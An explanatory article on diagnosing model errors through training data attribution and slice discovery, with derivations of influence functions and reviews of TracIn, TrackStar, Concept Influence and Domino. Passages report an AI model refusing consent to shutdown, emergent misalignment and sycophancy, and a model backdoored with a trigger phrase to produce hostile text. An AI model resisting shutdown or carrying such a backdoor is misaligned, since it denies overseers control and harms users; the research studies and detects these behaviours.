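# Tracing model failures to gaps in training data with the model's internal signals

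## What a gap in training data is, and how a model could show it

Machine-learning models that do well on average often do badly on some kinds of cases. A classifier for chest X-rays may miss a disease more often in women than in men, and a language model may get obscure facts wrong. Developers commonly suspect that the cause is a training-data gap, which is a kind of case with so few training examples, if any, that more of them would have reduced the model's errors on it. Researchers have built several methods that look for evidence of such gaps in the values a model computes while producing an answer, but they disagree about how much they can conclude from that evidence.

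Developers readily suspect that a model's error comes from a gap in its training data. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who build or use AI systems at work, then gave 31 developers a mock debugging tool with a misclassified bird photo and a wrong loan recommendation. The developers often blamed a training set that lacked diversity, and proposed collecting or synthesising more data. An interviewee from autonomous driving described extra data as a common way to overcome a model's shortcomings. Both samples were small and recruited largely through contacts and social media, so they show that the habit exists but give little evidence of how common it is. The habit is reasonable, since data is often the one thing a developer can change, but the same error can have half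 a dozen other causes, and more data fixes few of them.

### Training, gradients and representations

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. Each training example pairs an input with its correct answer, called the label. A loss function compares the model's output with the label and gives a score that is low if the model is confident and right, and high if it is confident and wrong. Training lowers the average loss over all examples by changing the parameters in many small steps. Each step uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases slightly, to move the parameters in a direction that reduces the loss.

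A model can do well on average and still fail on a small group. Waterbirds is a benchmark in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the birds appear against their usual background. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, count 4,795 training images, with 3,498 in the largest of the four bird-and-background groups and 56 in the smallest, waterbirds on land. A model that gets all 56 wrong and everything else right still scores 98.8% on its training data. As Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) explain in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, the majority therefore most influences what the model learns. The minority need not suffer from this if one rule is right for everybody, because the model can learn that rule from the majority's examples.

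A trained neural network processes an input in layers. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and together they form the model's representation of the input at that layer. A classifier computes its answer from the last representation alone, so two inputs with the same final representation get the same answer, even if they look different to a person. An "internal signal" is, loosely, anything computed from these activations other than the final answer.

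### Three kinds of gap

The most familiar kind of gap is a shortage of cases from one subgroup, meaning a set of cases that share a stated property, such as X-rays of women. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study in which Larrazabal and colleagues varied the share of women in the training data for chest X-ray classifiers. The classifiers were more accurate for each sex when that sex made up more of the training data. A classifier trained on both sexes did worse on the sex with fewer training cases than a classifier trained only on that sex.

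A second kind of gap is a missing combination. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) describes a training set with landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, but no waterbirds on land. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) describes a set of faces with every pairing of gender and hair colour except blond women. Counting waterbirds and land backgrounds separately would not reveal the gap in the first example. But every land background there appears with a landbird, so the background becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Nobody can close all such gaps, because forty yes-or-no attributes already make over a trillion combinations, so somebody has to decide which ones matter.

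In the third kind, a fact or concept is absent from the training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) created a clean example in *A Language Model from 1913* by training a 7.24-billion-parameter language model only on English text from 1700 to 1913. They gave it descriptions of 2,344 events dated between 1700 and 2025 and measured how improbable each description was under the model, in bits per byte of text. Improbability rose for events after the cutoff, while it stayed comparatively flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model. The measure uses only the probabilities that the model assigns, so it doesn't require questions and answers. However, it probably reflects unfamiliar vocabulary as well as missing knowledge of the events, since later events also come with later vocabulary.

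With an ordinary language model, nobody knows the boundary in advance, and a wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact was missing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the key name or date and checked whether it could supply the rest, either as a completion or in answer to a question. They then asked about the fact in four other ways, including in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. More training text is a remedy for facts that were never stored, but the rest call for changes to later training or to how the model is used.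 Developers probably prioritise Wikipedia in training, so the share of facts never stored is presumably higher for other sources.

### What the claim of a gap asserts

To say that a gap caused a failure is to make a claim about a second model, usually one that nobody has trained. Take the same training procedure and the same data, add more cases of the kind in question, and train again: the claim is that the new model would err less on such cases. In symbols, if D is the training data, G the kind of case and D⁺ the data with extra cases of G, the claim is that

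average error on G after training on D − average error on G after training on D⁺ > 0.

The averages run over repeated trainings, because two runs on identical data can give different results.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, show where such an improvement could come from by splitting a subgroup's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the given inputs. Bias is the extra error that arises because the model's typical prediction differs from the best one, and variance is the error that arises because predictions shift with the training sample. More samples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new measurements reduce noise. Petersen and colleagues add that underrepresentation, a low count or share of a subgroup, can affect bias and variance but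 not noise.

Chen and colleagues model the error of a subgroup with n training cases as

error = αn⁻ᵝ + δ,

where the first term shrinks as n grows and δ is the floor. Some invented numbers make the point. Let α be 1 and β be 0.5 for two subgroups that both show 15% error. The first has 100 training cases and a floor of 5%; with 400 cases its error falls to 10%. The second has 10,000 cases and a floor of 14%, and no quantity of further cases will take it below that. Their error rates are identical, and only the first has a gap worth filling. Estimating the curve from real data is harder. Chen and colleagues found that it fitted their tasks well, but Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found such fits unstable and fell back on straight lines.

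The effect of adding cases also depends on what they replace. Alloula and colleagues kept the training set the same size and varied a subgroup's share of it from 0 to 100%. Depending on the dataset and attribute, the slope of accuracy against share ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points as the share went from 0 to 100%. A slope of zero means that the subgroup's own cases taught the model no more about the subgroup than other cases did, though more data of any sort might still have helped.

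The definition also doesn't require subgroups to have equal shares of the data, because an unbalanced dataset can be fine. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an idealised mathematical setting to calculate accuracy on balanced test data for about 118,000 mixes of four subgroups. The balanced mix reached 0.921, and a tenth of all the mixes reached at least 0.918.

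### Other causes of the same error

| Cause | How it produces the error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | The model learns wrong answers for the subgroup | Better labels, such as biopsy results |
| Harder cases | The evidence is fainter or partly hidden | Better or different measurements |
| Shortcut | The model relies on a feature that fails for the subgroup | Cases that break the correlation, or training that discourages its use |
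| Different disease rates | Group membership itself becomes a clue to the label | A decision on whether the model should use that clue; comparison at matched rates |
| Missing input information | The outcome depends on something that nobody recorded | Additional variables |
| Limited model capacity | One simple rule has to serve groups that need different rules | A more flexible model |
| Faulty test set | The measured error differs from the real one | A corrected test set, before any change to the model |

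Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, shows how hard these are to tell apart. Larrazabal and colleagues' classifiers detected it less well in women even when every training image came from a woman, so a shortage of women could not fully explain the difference. Petersen and colleagues (2023) suggested that women's X-rays might be harder to read because breast tissue hides part of the chest. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found a better candidate explanation in chest drains, the tubes used as the standard treatment for pneumothorax. Drains are visible on X-rays, and the classifiers were more confident of disease when one was present. In one dataset, 23.0% of the men without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women without it.

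When Olesen and colleagues equalised the prevalence of drains in the test set, the difference between men and women was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that drains explain the difference, but not proof, because they did not retrain the model and a non-significant difference can still be real. If drains do explain it, collecting more X-rays of women would have been the wrong fix, and the developer might have done better to collect X-rays of pneumothorax without a drain and of drains without pneumothorax. A shortcut is therefore only partly an alternative to the gap explanation, because often there is a gap, but in a different kind of case from the one the developer has in mind.

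*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) examined a dermatology model that was less accurate for some ages than others. The model's representations encoded age, but the tests found no clear pattern of shortcut learning, so the difference in accuracy could still have come from different presentations of the same condition, small samples or poor labels. Difficulty alone can also cause a disparity. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports models that exaggerated differences in difficulty between groups even on balanced datasets, where neither a majority nor a shortcut could explain the result.

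To test the effect of wrong labels, Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one subgroup as healthy and repeated this for eleven pairings of dataset and attribute. Where the classifier could easily tell the subgroups apart from the image, accuracy fell for the mislabelled subgroup. Where it could not, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the correct labels in the other subgroup kept its predictions accurate. Such errors arise naturally when clinicians test some groups less often, a problem that *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) analyses, and collecting more records from the same clinics would add more of them.

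When disease rates differ between groups, somebody has to judge whether a model should use the difference, because data cannot settle that. In an example from Jones and Glocker, race predicts disease because access to healthcare is unequal. Different disease rates also distort comparisons between groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that some of the differences in error rates shrank when Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets to account for disease rates, age and racial imbalance. As for missing information, Petersen and colleagues point to hormone levels, which fluctuate more in women and affect many diagnoses. Without that measurement, women's cases will be harder for a model to diagnose, however many it was trained on.

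Petersen and colleagues advise checking the test set first. Random mistakes in its labels make a good model look worse than it is. Systematic mistakes that occur in both the training and the test data are more dangerous, because the model's wrong answers then match the wrong test labels and the failure goes unnoticed. Even with perfect labels, if the women in a test set are older than the men, a problem with age can look like a problem with sex.

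### Which signal answers which question

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods with different names use many of the same techniques and differ mainly in what they score. For example, the gradient with respect to the input gives a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image or text that most affect the output. Training data attribution can instead compare the gradients with respect to the parameters for a training example and a test case. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on that example would also have reduced the loss on the test case. Influence functions refine this comparison to estimate how the output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

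A model's representations can help show which group of cases fails. Slice discovery algorithms typically cluster test cases with similar representations, then pick out the clusters with many errors, called slices. A person still has to work out what the cases in a slice have in common. Sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that split activations into many features with few active at once, can help name the shared trait. In the pneumothorax example, a saliency map might highlight the drain, attribution might return training images with drains, and a slice might group the patients without one. A developer would still have to infer what to add to the training set.

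Some researchers think such signals can locate a gap well enough to guide what data a developer collects. Others think underrepresentation is often the wrong diagnosis. They can cite Alloula and colleagues' flat slopes and the intensive-care study *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), in which adding patients from a subgroup did not reliably improve accuracy for that subgroup. The strictest view is that only retraining on changed data and measuring the failure again can show whether a gap in the data caused it.

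## The case that errors can be traced to individual training examples

Each training step uses particular examples, so every error has a history that leads back to the training data. Researchers who build attribution methods think they can recover enough of that history to be useful. The direct method, leave-one-out retraining, deletes one example, trains the model again, and measures how the loss on the failed case changes. Ranking a million examples this way would take a million retrainings. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a formula from statistics to estimate the results of all these retrainings from a single trained model.

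### Deriving the influence function

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training examples, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

The derivation first treats deletion as a continuous change in an example's weight. It gives one example z an extra weight ε and defines θ̂(ε) as the parameters that minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Setting ε to 0 changes nothing, while setting it to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which is equivalent to deleting z. The rate at which θ̂(ε) changes at ε = 0 can therefore be used to extrapolate to the deletion without retraining.

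The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which records how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Write z′ for the test case that the model got wrong. By the chain rule, its loss changes at the rate

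dL(z′)/dε = −∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This is the influence function. Multiplying it by −1/n gives the estimated effect of deleting z:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive result means that the test loss would rise without z, so z was helping.

The training gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) measures how strongly the training example z affects the parameters. It is small if the model already fits z well, and large if z is an outlier or mislabeled. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the parameters. A parameter hardly moves if changing it would raise the loss on many other examples, but one example can move it a long way if few others depend on it. The test gradient ∇L(z′, θ̂) converts the parameter change into a change in loss on the failed case z′.

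Koh and Liang checked that the factors in the formula matter by removing them and testing the result on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. In fact, many of the 7s hurt because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. This is reasonable for simple models such as logistic regression but rarely holds for neural networks. Koh and Liang adjusted the formula for networks by adding a constant, called damping, to the Hessian. For a small image classifier, their estimates still had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of actual retraining.

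### An example small enough to check by hand

Suppose the training data are ten numbers, nine 0s and one 1. The model has a single parameter, the value it predicts for every example, and the loss is half the squared error. Training sets the parameter to the mean, 0.1. The failed test case has the value 1, so its loss is ½ × 0.9² = 0.405.

The gradient of ½(θ − z)² is θ − z. At θ = 0.1, the gradient is −0.9 for the test case, −0.9 for the single 1 in the training data, and 0.1 for each 0. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the inverse Hessian is also 1. The estimated effect of deleting the 1 is (1/10) × (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.081. The estimated effect of deleting a 0 is (1/10) × (−0.9) × 0.1 = −0.009. Adding a second 1 means setting ε = +1/10, which reverses the sign of the first estimate.

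| Change to the training data | New prediction | Actual change in test loss | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the 1 | 0 | +0.095 | +0.081 |
| Remove one 0 | 0.111 | −0.0099 | −0.009 |
| Add a second 1 | 0.182 | −0.070 | −0.081 |

The estimates have the right signs and are off by 9–15%. The formula extrapolates linearly, so it predicts equal and opposite effects from adding and removing the same example, but removing the only 1 hurts more than adding a second 1 helps. The discrepancy shrinks in larger datasets because each example has a smaller share of the average.

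The last row is the most relevant to finding gaps in training data. Applied to a model trained on the existing data, the formula correctly predicts that adding more 1s would reduce the error on 1s. However, the scores would be identical if the lone 1 were a labelling mistake.

### From one failure to a claim about the data

Koh and Liang's hospital example follows an error through to a diagnosis. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered about 20,000 patients with 127 features each. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not, which left four children, only one of whom had not returned. This in effect created a missing combination,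 children who did not return, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test set.

A developer who didn't know about the deletion might start by checking whether the model gave a large weight to the feature that marks a patient as a child. Koh and Liang tried this, but it didn't help because 14 other features had larger weights. They then picked one misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on the loss for that child. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient in the ranking. The child who had stayed out of hospital reduced the loss, while the three who had returned increased it. Using a variant of the formula that estimates the effect of changing a training example's features instead of its weight, they found that the "child" feature accounted for much of the influence.

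A developer could reasonably claim from this that the model had learned about children from four patients, most of them unrepresentative, and that it needed more examples of children who did not return. The ranking directly supports the first claim. The second also requires knowing that most diabetic children do not return within a month, which the ranking does not show.

The result was probably so clear because the child feature was so rare. If only four patients have it, few other examples constrain its weight, and the inverse Hessian magnifies their influence. This supports the method, because it suggests that influence scores tend to be high where data are sparse. But the setting was favourable, since the logistic regression had a feature called "child". An X-ray classifier has no such feature, so its developer would have to notice what the top-ranked images had in common. Koh and Liang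 also knew the right answer because they had made the gap themselves, and they don't report how many errors the model made on children before and after the patients were deleted.

### TracIn: adding up the training steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which estimates how much each training example reduced the test loss during training. It does not assume that training has reached a minimum or require a Hessian.

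Consider one training step on example z. It changes the parameters from θ to θ − η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size. For a small step, the test loss changes by roughly the test gradient multiplied by the movement, so it falls by about

η · ∇L(z′, θ) · ∇L(z, θ).

TracIn sums this quantity over all the steps that used z. The quantity is negative when the two gradients point in opposite directions. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with a positive total proponents and those with a negative total opponents. In the ten-number example, at the final prediction of 0.1, a step on the lone 1 would lower the test loss by 0.81η and a step on a 0 would raise it by 0.09η. The ordering is the same as before because, with one parameter, the Hessian is only a scaling factor.

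An idealised version uses the actual loss reductions, so the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in test loss. This requires training on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes as far too slow to be realistic. Real training averages the gradients of a batch of examples at each step, so Pruthi and colleagues divide the credit according to each example's gradient. Developers also do not save the parameters after every step, so the practical version sums over a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also affects which examples are found. In one image experiment, an early checkpoint turned up more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one turned up more mislabelled trucks,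 probably because the network had learned the classes at different times.

TracIn also treats duplicates differently from leave-one-out scoring. If a training set has ten nearly identical photos, deleting one changes little, so each gets a low leave-one-out score even if the ten together matter a great deal. TracIn gives credit to all ten. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one for a developer who wants to know what the model learned from.

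Influence functions and TracIn succeed most clearly at finding wrong labels, which can cause errors that look like they come from a gap in the training data. A mislabelled example tends to have a large influence on its own loss, because no other example supports its label. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, the wrong label that a trained model found most plausible. When both methods used only the network's last layer, the top fifth of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions.

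Pruthi and colleagues also used a ranking of training examples to infer a gap in the data. A network trained on 1.28 million photos mistook a microphone for a band-aid. The strongest proponents of the correct answer showed microphones of a different style, so they suggested that adding images like the misclassified one might fix the error. The suggestion is sensible, but they did not test it.

### Making the method affordable for language models

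Every part of the calculation is computationally demanding for large language models. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Each gradient has 8 billion entries, and there are hundreds of millions of training passages to compare. Datamodels, which learn the effect of data from many retrained models, are impractical when a single training run costs millions of dollars.

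One solution is to compress the gradients. Multiplying a gradient by a fixed random matrix gives a much shorter list of numbers, and the dot product of two such lists is close to that of the original gradients. A developer can compute the short lists once, store them, and compare them with any failure that turns up later. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built their method TrackStar on this idea. It processes each training passage and each test case in four steps:

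1. Compute the gradient of the loss, and divide each entry by its typical size. Otherwise a few parameters with habitually large gradients would dominate every comparison.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random matrix.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R records how the compressed gradient entries vary together and stands in for the Hessian. R draws on the test cases as well as the training data, so this step also plays down whatever all the test cases share, such as the wording of a question template.
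4. Scale the list to length 1, because long passages have large gradients and would otherwise come top for unrelated questions.

The score is the dot product of the two lists. Each list has been multiplied by R^(−1/2), so the product contains R⁻¹, which replaces the inverse Hessian.

Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data. The stored lists took up 87 terabytes. To test the rankings, they took 5,415 facts, retrieved the top ten passages for each, and gave the model one more training step on each passage. Each training step raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for passages found by BM25, a standard keyword search. When they left out the third and fourth steps of the method, the gain was only 0.04 points.

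Keyword search was better than TrackStar, though, at finding passages that stated the fact. It put one in the top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The passages that most affect an answer are often not the ones a person would cite as its source, which makes a ranking harder to interpret.

Chang and colleagues also traced the model's wrong answers on 1,592 of the facts. For 28.5% of these answers, the retrieved passages included support for the model's answer, often because it was also correct. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom while the test expected Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. Attribution was a good way to find this fault in the test. More of the retrieved passages matched only part of the question, for instance by sharing a name, which suggests that the model was guessing from loose associations. Such guessing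 would be expected if the facts were rare in the training data or missing from it, but Chang and colleagues did not test this by adding them.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, put more effort into approximating the Hessian. They replaced it with the closely related Gauss-Newton matrix and added damping so that the result always has an inverse. With these changes, the formula estimates what would happen if one started from the trained model, gave the example slightly more weight, and penalised any move away from the model's current parameters and outputs. It no longer estimates the effect of fully retraining the model without the example.

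Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to invert the matrix. It ignores interactions between layers, leaving one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for the weight connecting an input to an output is the product of the activation at the input and the gradient at the output. If these two numbers vary independently, the block can be built from two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block would have a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have a million each and are easy to invert. Since the independence is only approximate, EK-FAC keeps the main directions of the small matrices, their eigenvectors, and remeasures how much the gradients vary along each.

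Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation, but a developer needs to do it only once per model. An earlier iterative method needs up to thousands of steps for each new test case, and in Grosse and colleagues' comparisons EK-FAC was about as accurate and far faster. Calculating gradients for the whole training set still takes as much computation as the original training. Grosse and colleagues compressed the gradients of the test cases so that hundreds fitted in memory at once, which let them compare all of these with the training data in a single pass. Even so, they searched only a fraction of the data, typically about 10 million passages.

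Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a story in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. This is an impressive demonstration that rankings can reflect meaning, but it relies on interpreting selected examples, and the researchers did not retrain the model without these passages.

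The results from Grosse and colleagues also suggest that tracing an error to individual examples is difficult. In the eight test cases they plotted, no passage would have raised the log-probability of the answer by even 1, and most had a far smaller effect. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many passages together. A developer working with a language model therefore usually gets a sample of the many passages that contributed to an error and must work out what they share. The shared trait may not be the one the developer expects. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested smaller language models and found that influential passages were relevant on average but did not always have the property in question.

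Tracing methods are still getting faster. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small text model to predict how similar the gradients of two texts would be, so that scoring new texts requires no gradients. They used it to search for 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000. The model scored 0.646, where 1 is perfect, and took about six minutes including training. LESS, a gradient-based method, scored 0.659 and took 80 minutes. However, the small model was much less accurate on kinds of data it had not seen in training, which is a serious drawback for anyone investigating an unusual group of cases.

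### Concept Influence: tracing a trait instead of an answer

All these methods start from a particular answer, which contains much besides the fault. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that responded to a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks and privacy. Kowal and colleagues wanted to find the training examples that had made the model malicious, but ordinary influence functions traced the answer to examples about such things as legal terms and tax relief.

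They represented the trait as a direction v in the model's activations, such that the dot product of v with the activations is high when the trait is present. Such a direction can come from a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, or from a feature of a sparse autoencoder. Concept Influence then replaces the test loss in the influence function with this dot product. If a(x′) stands for the activations on a test input x′, the trait becomes stronger, as training example z gets more weight, at the rate

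−∇(v · a(x′))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The inverse Hessian and the training gradient are the same as before. For the revenge answer, this version returned training examples about crime, conspiracy theories and slavery.

Kowal and colleagues also derived two faster scores by treating the Hessian as the identity matrix and simplifying further. Projection Difference measures how much further the model's activations point along v on a training answer than on the model's own answer to the same prompt. Vector Filter skips the comparison and takes the dot product of v with the activations on the training answer. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about the same as ordinary influence functions, while Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57. The times for the two gradient-based methods, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, exclude fitting the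 Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each dataset, ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" trait, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. Another language model graded the answers.

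Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the evil score on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did best on each. Training on only the top 10–20% could make the model much worse than training on everything. With insecure code, the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the top-ranked examples alone produced one about ten times as high. The scores that take little compute did well where the bad data resembled the test prompts, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic, presumably because a wrong sum does not look malicious. When the trait was sycophancy instead of evil, Projection Difference beat Concept Influence on two of the four datasets.

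Kowal and colleagues retrained the model, so their evidence is much stronger than a list of plausible-looking examples. But it concerns harmful data that was present, which a developer can confirm as the cause by deleting it. To confirm that a gap caused a failure, someone first has to find or create the missing examples.

Developers do not have to know the trait in advance. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to compare the model's features before and after this training, then computed Concept Influence for the new features. The resulting rankings separated the examples with the trigger from the rest with an average precision of 0.946, where chance would give 0.5. A developer might use the same approach on a failure that nobody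 has yet described, though a hidden trigger is an unusually distinct target.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on real data, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2–3% were toxic. Training a model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The best result came from training on the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter rated safest, which gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. These differences in evil score are small, and this is only one dataset. Still, the most successful method on real data relied entirely on the model's representations, without using gradients or estimating what training on an example would do.

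## The case that a model's representations show which groups it lacks

Training data attribution usually starts from a single failure, but developers often have hundreds and want to know what the failures have in common. Slice discovery algorithms search for this in the representations of the test cases.

### Why a failing group should stand out

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. A classifier's answer depends only on its last representation, so if two groups have the same correct answer and the same distribution of representations, the classifier must have the same error rate on both. If it does worse on one of them, the distributions must differ, and a larger gap in accuracy requires a larger difference between them. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions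 had representations of benign lesions that separated into images with a brightly coloured patch and images without one, although the labels didn't record patches.

The argument does not guarantee that a group that stands out is one a person would recognise, because errors always differ from correct answers in this sense, even if they have nothing else in common. The argument also holds whatever caused the errors. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish "inherent hardness", where a group looks so much like another class that any model would make mistakes on it, from imbalance, where training gives a group little weight because it is small. They construct datasets in which a standard model's accuracy on a rare group falls towards zero as the group's share of the data does, while a model trained to do well on its worst group gets nearly everything right. Rarity alone can therefore cause failure,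 but finding a cluster of errors does not show that rarity caused them.

### Clustering cases together with their errors

Most slice discovery algorithms follow some version of this procedure:

1. Represent each test case as a list of numbers, using the failing model or another one.
2. Shorten the lists, because clustering is easier with fewer numbers.
3. Cluster the cases, taking the model's errors into account.
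4. Rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them.
5. Describe what the cases in the top clusters share.

The third step uses the errors because ordinary clustering finds whichever groups are most distinct. It might separate indoor photos from outdoor ones even if the model does equally well on both.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced an algorithm that later work still uses as a standard of comparison. For photos, Domino takes its representations from CLIP, a separate model trained on 400 million images with text so that a picture and its description have similar representations. It reduces each representation to 128 numbers by keeping the directions along which the data vary most. It then fits a mixture model, which treats each case as a member of one of several hidden slices. If zᵢ is the representation of case i, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the classifier's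 prediction, fitting maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) · P(zᵢ | slice j) · P(yᵢ | slice j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | slice j)^γ.

P(slice j) is the share of all cases that belong to slice j. P(zᵢ | slice j) is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Each slice has its own centre and spread, and the value is high for cases near the slice's centre. The last two factors are the proportion of the slice's cases that have the label yᵢ and the proportion for which the classifier predicted ŷᵢ. The inner sum runs over all slices because nobody knows which one a case belongs to. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each case's probability of belonging to each slice and adjusting the slices to match those estimates.

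The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the representation. Suppose a case is equally close to two slices of the same size, shape and mix of labels, but the classifier predicted "healthy" for 90% of the first and 50% of the second. If the classifier also predicted "healthy" for this case, the case is 1.8 times as likely to belong to the first slice as to the second when γ = 1. With γ = 10, which Eyuboglu and colleagues used, it is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as likely. A high γ produces slices with consistent errors, but the cases in them may have little else in common.

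Domino fits 25 slices and ranks them by how much the proportions of labels and predictions differ. If 95% of the patients in a slice have a disease and the classifier predicts it for 20% of them, the proportions differ by 0.75 for both "disease" and "healthy", so the slice scores 1.5. A slice with equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms would score 0 even if every answer in it were wrong. Domino makes such slices unlikely by starting each one with examples that mostly share a label and a prediction.

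To describe a slice, Domino averages the representations of the slice's examples and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, which leaves what is distinctive about the slice. It then searches a list of several thousand phrases for the one whose CLIP representation has the highest dot product with this difference.

### Tests with planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained model and a planted slice on which the model did worse. They planted slices by making a subgroup rare, by correlating the label with another attribute, or by giving a subgroup wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For 35% of the rare slices in photos, the first phrase Domino returned was the slice's name or a synonym.

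Finding and naming slices automatically is impressive, but algorithms generally found rare slices less accurately than the others, and only 202 of the 1,235 slices were rare. For correlations in photos, simply sorting cases by label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model. Domino's output also doesn't show whether rarity, a correlation or wrong labels caused the errors in a slice.

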